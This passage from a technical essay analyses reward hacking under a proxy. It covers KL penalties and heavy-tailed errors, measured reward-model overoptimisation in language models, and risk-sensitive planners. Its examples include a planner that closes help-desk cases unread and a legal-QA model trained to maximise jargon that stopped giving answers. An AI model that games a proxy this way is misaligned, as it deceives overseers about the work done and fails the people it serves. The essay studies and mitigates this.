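A KL penalty protects true utility if very large errors in the proxy are rare enough and the errors are independent of true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a planner can get an enormous proxy score with almost no KL penalty while true utility stays the same. If the errors depend on true utility, optimizing the proxy harder can lower true utility even when the errors are light-tailed. This second problem is the more likely explanation for most of the failures researchers have measured in language models.

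### When the penalty works

Suppose V and X are independent under the reference, and both are normal with mean 0. V has variance 1 and X has variance σ². The exponential tilt multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(λU), which equals exp(λV) × exp(λX), so it acts on the two quantities separately. Multiplying a normal density by exp(λx) shifts its mean by λ times its variance. The tilt therefore raises the average V to λ and the average X to λσ², at a cost of λ²(1 + σ²)/2 nats. Eliminating λ gives

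average V = √(2 × KL / (1 + σ²))

If the errors have the same variance as the true utilities (σ² = 1), a planner that moves 9 nats from the reference gets an average V of 3. With σ² = 9 it gets 1.34, and with a perfect proxy 4.24. Error slows the rise in average V, but V keeps rising as the planner moves further from the reference, so there is no best point to stop.

Part of this result holds without normal distributions. If the error X and true utility V are independent under the reference distribution, the tilt reweights V only by exp(λV), so average V cannot fall as λ rises. If average V does fall, X and V must be dependent under the reference.

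### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is less than ε.

The proof moves a probability of c/t to outcomes above a large threshold t. Each of these outcomes is worth more than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has increased. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

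For example, suppose the proxy score follows a Pareto distribution in which the probability of exceeding t is t⁻² for every t above 1. The mean score is 2, and outcomes that score above t have an average score of 2t.

| Probability moved | Threshold | New mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 22 | 0.011 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 2,002 | 0.020 |

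In the first row, the probability of outcomes above 10,000 rises from one in 100 million to one in a thousand. These outcomes then add 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 to the mean. Raising the mean of a standard normal distribution by 20 would require a KL divergence of 200 nats.

A divergence this small also limits how much true utility can change. If V has a standard normal distribution under the reference, a plan within 0.00015 nats of the reference can change the average V by at most √(2 × 0.00015), or about 0.017, in either direction. The planner's score has risen from 2 to 22, but the people it works for have gained practically nothing. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because for any fixed penalty per nat there is a plan with an even higher score and a smaller divergence.

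Such a plan would also be hard to notice. It matches the reference in all but one case in 100,000, so someone who inspected 10,000 of its outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### The exact conditions

The failure and the guarantee rest on different assumptions.

- **For the failure**, the proxy must be heavy-tailed under the reference, with a finite mean, and V must be light-tailed. Error and utility need not be independent. To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues also assume that each action has a fixed effect and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both hold when a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores a complete answer.
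- **For the guarantee**, X and V must both be light-tailed and independent of each other, V must have no upper limit, and U must have a continuous distribution. The average V then grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The failure requires V to be light-tailed, because otherwise a tiny KL divergence could change the average of V by a large amount in an unpredictable direction.

The guarantee requires large errors to become rare faster than *every* exponential, as normal errors do, which is stricter than the usual definition of "light-tailed". Let V be standard normal and let the error X follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is not heavy-tailed by the usual definition. The tilt raises the average V to λ and the average X to 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 1 the average error becomes infinite and the penalised objective no longer has a maximum, so the tilt never raises the average V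 above 1.

If the proxy's errors aren't independent of true utility V, the average V may not grow without limit as the planner demands higher proxy scores, even if the errors are light-tailed and the proxy is right on average at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal. The proxy is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has normal errors with variance 4 inside it. Large errors are much more common than large utilities, so a planner that accepts only very high proxy scores ends up almost entirely inside the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues state that the average V then approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because a higher V still helps an outcome to pass the threshold, but they are right that it doesn't grow without limit.

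### Which plan would a planner find?

The theorem proves that some bad plans have excellent scores, but Kwa and colleagues note that other plans do too. Which plan a trained system ends up with depends on how training goes. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case true utility could grow too.

They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do by adjusting the penalty. Their argument, which is informal and not a theorem, concerns a planner that can change the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. In the Pareto example, suppose it exploits errors 1% of the time. Doubling their size adds 0.01 × ln 4 = 0.014 nats of divergence. If the planner has used 1 nat to improve V, giving an average of 1.41, it can free 0.014 nats by letting V fall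 by 0.01. It can therefore double its reward from exploitation with very little loss of quality, and the same trade remains attractive until there is no quality left to give up.

Training could also go wrong if the developer passes the average reward through a function with a ceiling. Near the ceiling, more reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so the easiest way to improve it is to reduce the penalty by moving back toward the reference. A plan that exploits a few huge errors can do that and keep its score.

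Limiting the reward for each outcome removes the heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues recommend it where it does no damage. Researchers have long clipped score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. But clipping would give a stock-trading program the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Limiting rewards also solves only the heavy-tail problem. At the railway junction in the previous section, no score was above 1, and enough optimization pressure still caused train crashes.

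### Benign, weak and strong regimes

The same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider a planner that picks at random among outcomes with a proxy score above t, much as a quantiliser does. If X is independent of V and has sufficiently heavier tails, the average V returns to its reference value as t rises. If X has tails lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit.

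With V standard normal and X following the Pareto distribution above, the average V is about 0.20 among the top 1% of outcomes and about 0.02 among the top 0.01%. Most outcomes in the smaller group are there because of a huge error, which carries no information about V.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies the classification of Goodhart effects as benign, weak or strong to the training of AI systems, drawing on results that others proved for particular families of distributions. The effect is benign if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, the effect becomes weak and then strong. When it is strong, further optimisation lowers the goal, in some cases without limit.

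By that definition, the drop from 0.20 to 0.02 is already strong. But the planner can't do worse than the reference as long as error and utility are independent, because a higher V always makes an outcome more likely to pass the threshold. So the weight of the tails doesn't determine how much harm is possible. True utility can fall below its starting point only if the proxy tends to overrate bad outcomes.

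Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because people's goals have many aspects that the proxy leaves free to vary, and nobody can measure the tail of the error without a formula for the goal itself. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation fixed by principle, since they can't find in advance the point where more optimisation starts to harm the goal. The claim that nobody can measure the tail supports caution, but it doesn't make the strong regime likely, since an unknown tail could be light. The claim is also too broad. People can often judge individual outputs even when they can't write down what makes them good. When they can, their judgments are enough to estimate where true quality peaks.

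### Overoptimisation in trained models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, kept a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

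They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

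where α and β depend on the proxy model. In the case with independent normal errors, true utility is simply a constant times d, so β measures how far reality departs from that case. With best-of-n the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at four times the divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, the same descent takes 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

They chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula also fit the new data, which is better evidence for it than its fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the peak. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same divergence.

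Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty even widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They set it to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs, and they warn that its effect may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a budget in nats that is safe for one method may be wrong for another.

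Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that collecting new comparisons as the model changes would help. If developers retrain the proxy k times along the way, the predicted gain in gold reward is βd ln k. The paper didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

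### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

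Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for text with the highest possible Starling score. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. It was so improbable under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. In the Pareto example, a divergence of 0.011 nats was enough to raise the average reward by 20.

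So the search found no way to get a huge score from these reward models with only a small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues point out that it could have missed one among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and that light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier. A system rewarded with money or another real-world quantity could face a very different distribution, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

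Light tails and independence together rule out overoptimisation, and these tails are light, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think that error and utility were not independent, because text that earns a large undeserved score may do so through features that people dislike. They leave open two other explanations, that a better search would find heavy tails in open models or that OpenAI's reward models had them. Dependence seems the best of the three explanations, and Gao and colleagues describe how it could arise. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the optimised model then writes answers so long that they get worse. The proxy's error is then largest for the answers that have become worse.

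### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not fit a clean formula to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

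σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the bound for a perfect proxy from the normal case. The second part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the planner has no data on the rest. Divergence beyond roughly ln(pM) is therefore useless, and the sensible divergence budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second part by 37% if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

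To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes it from √(ln M). When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit was looser, at 95% to 96%, and ln M fit slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy.

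The theory explains why true reward levels off, but not why it falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and maximising such an estimate never lowers true reward on average. Real proxies are worse estimates, so they lack this guarantee. Aouad and colleagues reasonably recommend matching the budget to the data to avoid overoptimisation, but their theorem shows only that a larger budget brings no further gain.

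### Hacking by sampling alone

Overoptimisation doesn't require training the language model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study models that draw several answers and choose among them.

Suppose a proxy ranks answers correctly, except that the 5% it ranks highest are worthless. An answer's true reward is 0 if it is in that top 5%, and otherwise equals its rank on the proxy, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

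| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of choosing a worthless answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 92% | 0.07 |

The method works best with four answers. By fifty, it has lost most of the value that a single answer would have had, while the KL divergence stays within 3 nats.

Unlike a general KL budget, best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, so it shares the quantiliser's guarantee. It is therefore much less dangerous when the proxy's mistakes are extremely rare than when they are fairly common. If the worthless answers made up one in a million instead of one in twenty, best-of-50 would return one at most once in 20,000 attempts.

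Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-n satisfies, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the number of samples grows. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single peak is easy to find, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates where it is from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. Someone has to supply those true scores once, perhaps from a more expensive reward model.

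In one experiment they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong about the highest-scoring ones. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, choosing among the samples less greedily gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A more realistic experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model, with either accurate labels or 25% label noise. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. In others, the proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, and it was best to ignore the proxy.

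### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on legal questions with yes-or-no answers. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for a correct answer. The training included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02.

The model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 7.2% because it had mostly stopped answering. The share of responses that ended with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Among the 35 or so responses that still gave one, 65.7% were correct, up from 55.6%, but this sample is too small to show that the model had kept its ability.

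Sahoo and Shenk prove that never committing to an answer is an optimal response to such a proxy. However, the length limit in their experiment may have cut the answers off, which would explain the result more simply. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, the proxy rewarded more words than would fit, and the model was told to put its answer at the end. By the end of training, the responses filled all the available space. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this explanation and say that testing the model with a higher limit would show whether it is correct. They also used only one training run.

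Early in training, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% while the recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. If that figure covers whole responses, the change in the model can't explain the whole drop, because a divergence of K nats can change the probability of any event by at most √(K/2), which is 6 percentage points for the recorded 0.00725. But training programs of this kind often report the average divergence per token, in which case a 200-token response would be about 1.5 nats from the reference. Some of the drop may also be chance, given so few questions. Anyone who sets a KL budget should check whether the unit is a token or a whole response, because the two can differ by a factor of hundreds.

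### Small changes in action, large changes in the world

So far the penalty has applied to outcomes or whole answers. For an agent that acts over many steps, designers often penalise changes in its choice of action at each step, but a small change in action can have large consequences. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan showed such a penalty can be ineffective. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising changes in how often the agent visits each state instead.

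Suppose a warehouse robot starts each shift by choosing between the loading bay and a corridor where it blocks the fire exit, then stays in the chosen place for 1,000 steps. The reference policy chooses the corridor 1% of the time. A planner that always chooses it diverges from the reference by ln 100 = 4.6 nats at the first decision and by nothing afterwards. Averaged over the shift, the divergence is only 0.0046 nats per step, but the robot now blocks the exit every shift instead of one shift in a hundred. A penalty on the distribution of states visited would be based on the full 4.6 nats.

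Adding up the divergence over the shift instead of averaging it would also reveal the change. But a total of 4.6 nats could come from either one disastrous decision or a slightly different route at every step. Counting states helps distinguish these cases only if harmless variations in route lead to the same states. Kwa and colleagues point out that it doesn't help with heavy tails, because their theorem also applies to a divergence between distributions of states.

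### When the reference is itself a prediction

A KL penalty can also fail when designers want the planner to stay close to what a trustworthy person would do, but the penalty measures its distance from a program that predicts what that person would do. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a planner can stay close to such a predictor and still behave in unwanted ways.

Suppose a bookkeeper would never send the firm's money to an unknown account. Measured against the bookkeeper's true behaviour, such a transfer has zero probability and an infinite KL penalty. But a predictor of that behaviour has to give the transfer some probability. Suppose it uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. After 10,000 ordinary days without such a transfer, the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 10,002, so a planner that makes the transfer for certain incurs a penalty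 of 9.2 nats. On a kind of day that isn't in the record, the same rule gives a probability of one half, and the penalty is only 0.69 nats.

The penalty is therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, where a proxy is most likely to be wrong. A planner that could predict this would have a reason to create such situations. Real language models generalise much better than Laplace's rule, so these numbers exaggerate the danger, but any predictor that accurately represents its own uncertainty must give some probability to things the person would never do. More data helps less in situations that the planner creates than in situations like those in the data.

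### Other measures of divergence

Some researchers have replaced KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. Khalaf and colleagues mention work, including that of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, that uses chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the reference of (q/p − 1)². It comes with a simple guarantee. The average error under q can exceed the average error under p by at most

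√(chi-squared divergence × variance of X under p)

A limit on chi-squared divergence bounds the increase in average error whenever the error's variance is finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed distributions. For instance, if the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³, the variance is 0.75, so a plan with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average error by at most 0.87, while a KL limit would leave the increase unbounded.

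The Pareto distribution with tail t⁻² is a borderline case because its variance is infinite. The two plans that raised the mean to 22 have KL divergences of 0.011 and 0.00015, but both have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so a chi-squared penalty doesn't shrink when the planner moves to more extreme scores. A planner could still get round a chi-squared limit by spreading small increases in probability over a huge range of scores. But raising the mean by 20 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 would require outcomes with scores above 10⁸⁰, so this is unlikely to matter in practice.

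Limiting the largest ratio, as a quantiliser does, works even with infinite variance. Choosing from the top tenth of this Pareto distribution gives an average score of 6.3, and no plan under the same limit can do better. But the limit also restricts real improvement. Even with a perfect proxy, a quantiliser must make the best outcomes about 283 times as likely to raise the average of a standard normal V to 3. If the proxy is mistaken, the same quantiliser can increase the expected harm from that mistake by the same factor.

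## Risk-seeking and risk-averse planning with a proxy

A risk-sensitive planner considers how much a plan's utility varies, as well as its average. Random error in the proxy makes a plan more attractive to a risk-seeking planner. A risk-averse planner may prefer a plan that reliably exploits the proxy to one that pursues the true goal with uncertain results. Risk aversion protects the true goal only if the planner's model allows for error in the proxy and assigns more uncertainty to harmful plans than to good ones.

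### The exponential criterion

The standard way of building in an attitude to risk is to score a plan by the exponential criterion,

C(θ) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θU)]

where E is the average over the forecast for that plan. Ortega and Braun interpret this number as a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed utility that a planner would accept in exchange for the gamble. A planner with θ above zero is risk-seeking, and one with θ below zero is risk-averse. (The "risk" of active inference, which is the outcome divergence, is something else.)

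Suppose the managers of a help desk score each plan by the number of cases it closes in a day. Solving customers' problems closes 4 cases on a hard day and 8 on an easy one, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. The mean is 6 and the variance is 4.

For small θ, the criterion is approximately the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. This follows from expanding E[exp(θU)] as 1 + θE[U] + θ²E[U²]/2 and taking the logarithm, using ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. The θ² terms sum to θ²/2 times the variance, and dividing by θ gives the result. The approximation is exact if U is normally distributed, but otherwise it can be badly wrong when θ is large.

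| θ | Value of solving cases | Mean + (θ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4.07 | −14 |
| −1 | 4.67 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 5.80 | 5.8 |
| 0 (limit) | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 7.33 | 8 |
| 10 | 7.93 | 26 |

The true value always lies between the worst and best possible outcomes, approaching the worst as θ becomes very negative and the best as θ becomes very positive.

The plan with the highest C(θ) also has the highest average of exp(θU)/θ, so a risk-sensitive planner still maximises expected utility, but with a transformed utility function. Because this transformed utility rises whenever U rises, changing θ can change how the planner ranks gambles but not how it ranks certain outcomes.

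The criterion has a long history in engineering. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, credit Jacobson with introducing it for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. For such systems, a risk-sensitive controller's corrections depend on how noisy the system is, unlike an ordinary controller's. Suppose missing a target by x costs x²/2 and the noise has variance 0.5. At θ = −1, the controller treats a miss it could have planned to avoid as twice as costly as it is, and at θ = 1 as two-thirds as costly. At θ = −2, every plan has a value of minus infinity, so the controller cannot rank them.

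### Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts

The criterion is also the solution of a KL-penalised problem. If p is the forecast for a plan and q* is its exponential tilt, the formula behind KL control becomes, for any forecast q and with θ in place of λ,

E_q[U] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p) = C(θ) − (1/θ) KL(q‖q*)

As before, C(θ) is the highest value that the left-hand side can take if θ is positive. If θ is negative, the last term can only raise the right-hand side, so C(θ) is the lowest value:

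- **θ > 0:** C(θ) = maximum over q of E_q[U] − (1/θ) KL(q‖p)
- **θ < 0:** C(θ) = minimum over q of E_q[U] + (1/|θ|) KL(q‖p)

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) states this duality for bounded utilities. It describes the risk-averse case as a game in which the planner picks a plan and an opponent picks the worst forecast that stays reasonably close to the original.

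At the help desk with θ = −1, the opponent raises the probability of a hard day from 50% to 98%. This lowers the average to 4.07 cases. Adding the 0.60 nats of divergence gives 4.67, the value in the table.

Ortega and Braun point out that q can describe either what somebody does or what they believe. In KL control, the planner brings about q, so for positive θ, maximizing over q is not delusional. If q describes events outside the planner's control, the same formula describes wishful thinking. For negative θ, an actor would be deliberately choosing the worst options, and Ortega and Braun call the extreme case "anti-rational". The formula then makes more sense as a description of a pessimist's beliefs.

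The duality implies that the best achievable value of a KL control problem is a risk-seeking valuation of its reference, with θ = λ. Variance in the proxy raises this value, whether it comes from true utility or from error. Suppose a developer chooses between two starting points for training by comparing their best values of the KL-penalised objective at λ = 1.

| | First reference | Second reference |
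|---|---|---|
| Average V before training | 0 | −1 |
| Variance of V | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the error X | 0 | 9 |
| Best value of the objective | 0.5 | 4 |
| Average V after training | 1 | 0 |

V and X are independent and normally distributed, and X has a mean of zero. The second reference has a much higher penalised score, but it gives less true utility both before and after training. Its score is higher because the variance of the error adds 4.5 to it. A developer who applies the right KL penalty can therefore still be misled by comparing penalised scores from different references.

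### Optimism in planning as inference

One popular way to plan is to assume success and infer which actions probably led to it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains this method and where it goes wrong. He adds to the model an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", whose probability is exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them makes them so. The planner then assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of its actions.

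If each action has only one possible result, this works well, and a sequence of actions becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. If results depend partly on chance, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus

ln E[exp(value of the next state)]

This is the exponential criterion with θ = 1, so the planner is risk-seeking.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 5 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, but the planner values it at ln(0.9 + 0.1e⁵) = 2.76. If its prior gives both actions equal probability, it will choose the gamble 85% of the time.

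Assuming success changes the planner's probabilities for the gamble's outcome as well as for its own actions. The inferred chance of winning rises from 10% to 94%, because a gamble that led to success probably paid off. The forecast average is then 4.71, and the criterion subtracts 1.96 nats for the distance between this forecast and the real odds, leaving 2.76. In Levine's words, the method assumes "a degree of control over the dynamics that is unrealistic in most control problems".

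His solution is to let the planner adjust only its actions, while the results of each action keep their real probabilities. Within that limit, the planner still looks for the distribution over whole sequences of events that is closest to the one given by assuming success. This is a form of variational inference that maximises a lower bound on the log-evidence for success instead of the log-evidence itself. The planner then takes an ordinary average of the next state's value, so the certain reward is worth 1 and the gamble 0.5.

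The corrected planner still chooses the gamble 38% of the time because its objective also favors variety in its actions. Multiplying all rewards by ten reduces that share to 0.7%. It also makes the uncorrected planner more optimistic, so it values the gamble at 4.77 on the original scale.

The correction makes the planner's forecast realistic, but proxy error doesn't come from the forecast. If a hack is certain to produce a proxy score of 5, both the original and corrected planners value it at 5. The correction does help when an undeserved score is unlikely. If the 10% chance of a 5 is really the chance of a sensor malfunction, the original planner seeks out the malfunction, while the corrected one weights it by its real probability.

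### Robustness to a changed world

Engineers value risk aversion because planning for bad luck better prepares a system for conditions that differ from the expected ones. For example, Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested them with lengths between 0.2 and 0.8. The ordinary agent's performance dropped considerably when the length changed, while the risk-sensitive agent's dropped less.

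The duality provides a guarantee. If the real distribution of events is within ε nats of the forecast, then for negative θ

average utility ≥ C(θ) − ε/|θ|

Noorani and colleagues use this to limit the probability of a very low total reward. The inequality holds for any plan, and maximising C(θ) selects the plan with the highest guaranteed minimum. (Their theorem also covers positive θ, but there it limits the probability of a *high* reward, which is no protection.)

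More risk aversion does not always give a better guarantee. If the odds of a hard day at the help desk might be wrong by up to 0.1 nats, the worst possible average is 5.12 cases, with hard days 72% of the time. Setting θ = −0.24 guarantees exactly that average, while θ = −1 guarantees only 4.57. The setting θ = −1 is right for a much larger change in the odds, of about 0.6 nats.

The guarantee does not cover a proxy that measures the wrong thing. In Noorani and colleagues' definition, the starting conditions and the effects of actions may change, as they do with a longer pole, but the reward function stays the same.

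### A dependable hack

Now suppose the help desk's software lets staff close up to five cases a day without reading them. Closing a case this way helps nobody, so its true value is 0, but the proxy counts every closed case. The proxy is accurate for cases that staff have solved.

| Plan | Proxy | True utility | C at θ = 0 | C at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 4 or 8 | 4 or 8 | 6 | 4.67 |
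| Close cases unread | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A risk-neutral planner solves the problems. A risk-averse planner closes cases unread, losing an average of 6 in true utility to avoid the risk of a day with only 4 closed cases. The choice switches at θ = −0.61.

The example is artificial, but cheating is often more predictable than honest work. Silencing the reports in the care home guaranteed a result of "few", whereas repairing the floors left a 20% chance of "many". Ring and Orseau's delusion box could show the maximum reward for ever. No degree of risk aversion makes a planner prefer anything else to a guaranteed maximum, because C(θ) can't exceed the best possible outcome.

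A risk-averse planner can also be pessimistic about the wrong outcomes, because its forecast shifts probability toward outcomes with low proxy scores. At the railway junction, the program gave crashes its highest score, so evaluating the reference with θ = −10 makes delays more common in the forecast and lowers the probability of a crash from 1% to less than 0.01%.

Risk aversion does help, but only when cheating can fail and failure lowers the proxy score. If the software sometimes detected unread cases and subtracted 20 from the day's score, a risk-averse planner would stop closing them at a lower chance of detection than a risk-neutral one would.

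### Robustness to a changed reward

A KL penalty provides a different kind of robustness, to certain changes in the reward itself. Suppose an opponent can subtract an amount D(o) from the proxy score of each outcome, where D may be negative for some outcomes. The opponent may use any D for which the average of exp(λD) under the reference p is at most 1. Then for every q that has a finite divergence from p,

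E_q[U] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p) = minimum over permitted D of E_q[U − D]

The earlier bound on the average error under a KL penalty implies that any permitted D averages at most (1/λ) KL(q‖p) under q, so an opponent can reduce the score by at most the penalty. The choice D = (1/λ) ln(q/p) is permitted and reduces the score by exactly that amount. A planner that maximises utility minus a KL penalty therefore chooses the best plan against an opponent who sees the plan and then subtracts the most from the outcomes whose probability the plan has raised by the largest factor relative to p.

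If true utility is U − D for some permitted D, average true utility is guaranteed to be at least the penalised score. The set of permitted D is narrow, though. The average of D under the reference can't be above zero, so the proxy can't overrate ordinary behaviour on average. D also can't lower the utility of an outcome with reference probability p(o) by more than ln(1/p(o))/λ. At λ = 5, this limit is 0.92 for a 1% outcome and 2.76 for a one-in-a-million outcome. The railway program overrates crashes by 1, which exceeds the 0.92 limit, so the guarantee needs the correction for large errors that gave the earlier minimum of 0.58.

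The permitted set shrinks as λ rises, so more optimisation pressure makes the planner less robust to reward errors, as expected with a weaker penalty.

This is compatible with the finding that the value of KL control is a risk-seeking valuation, because the planner combines the two attitudes. It chooses the best distribution it can bring about, which raises the value of a varied reference, but it scores that distribution as if an opponent had lowered the rewards. Neither attitude protects against an error that is common under the reference and raises the planner's score.

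### Doubts about the utility itself

The averse planner at the help desk considered uncertainty about how many cases it would close, but not about how much closing them was worth. It can consider both by averaging over possible true utilities as well as possible events. Suppose it gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that closing cases unread does serious harm, worth −10, and otherwise accepts the score of 5. At θ = −1, the value of closing cases unread is

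−ln(0.9e⁻⁵ + 0.1e¹⁰) = −7.70

Solving the problems is still worth 4.67, so the planner now does that.

The planner's choice here came mostly from its doubt rather than its risk aversion. A risk-neutral planner with the same doubt would value closing cases unread at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, compared with 6 for solving the problems, so it would make the same choice. Risk aversion would change the choice if the software let staff close seven cases unread and the planner gave only a 5% probability to serious harm. The risk-neutral planner would then value closing the cases unread at 6.15 and do so, while the averse planner would value it at −7.00 and solve the problems.

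In this version, a risk-neutral planner behaves well only if its doubt is at least about 5.9%, while at θ = −1 a doubt of one in 2.6 million is enough. This sensitivity helps if the planner suspects the right plans, but it also makes almost any plan look terrible if the planner can imagine a sufficiently bad consequence. If the planner gave both plans the same 10% probability of serious harm, their values would be almost equal, with closing seven cases unread very slightly ahead. Risk aversion therefore favours whichever plan the planner thinks it understands best. That plan may be honest work, or it may be a hack that the planner has carried out thousands of times without seeing any harm.

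A planner that is certain its proxy is right repeats the original failure, because it assigns no uncertainty to a hack that reliably scores well. Someone has to build in uncertainty about the proxy, and that uncertainty has to be larger where the proxy is less accurate.

### Discounting rewards that people and models disagree about

Disagreement is one possible source of doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes reducing the value of an action when several estimates of it conflict. The agent trains five value estimators that start from different random settings, and measures how much they disagree by the standard deviation of their estimates, s₁. It also receives reward estimates from three annotators, whose standard deviation is s₂. With the settings used in the experiments, the score of an action is

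average estimated value / (1 + s₁ + s₂)

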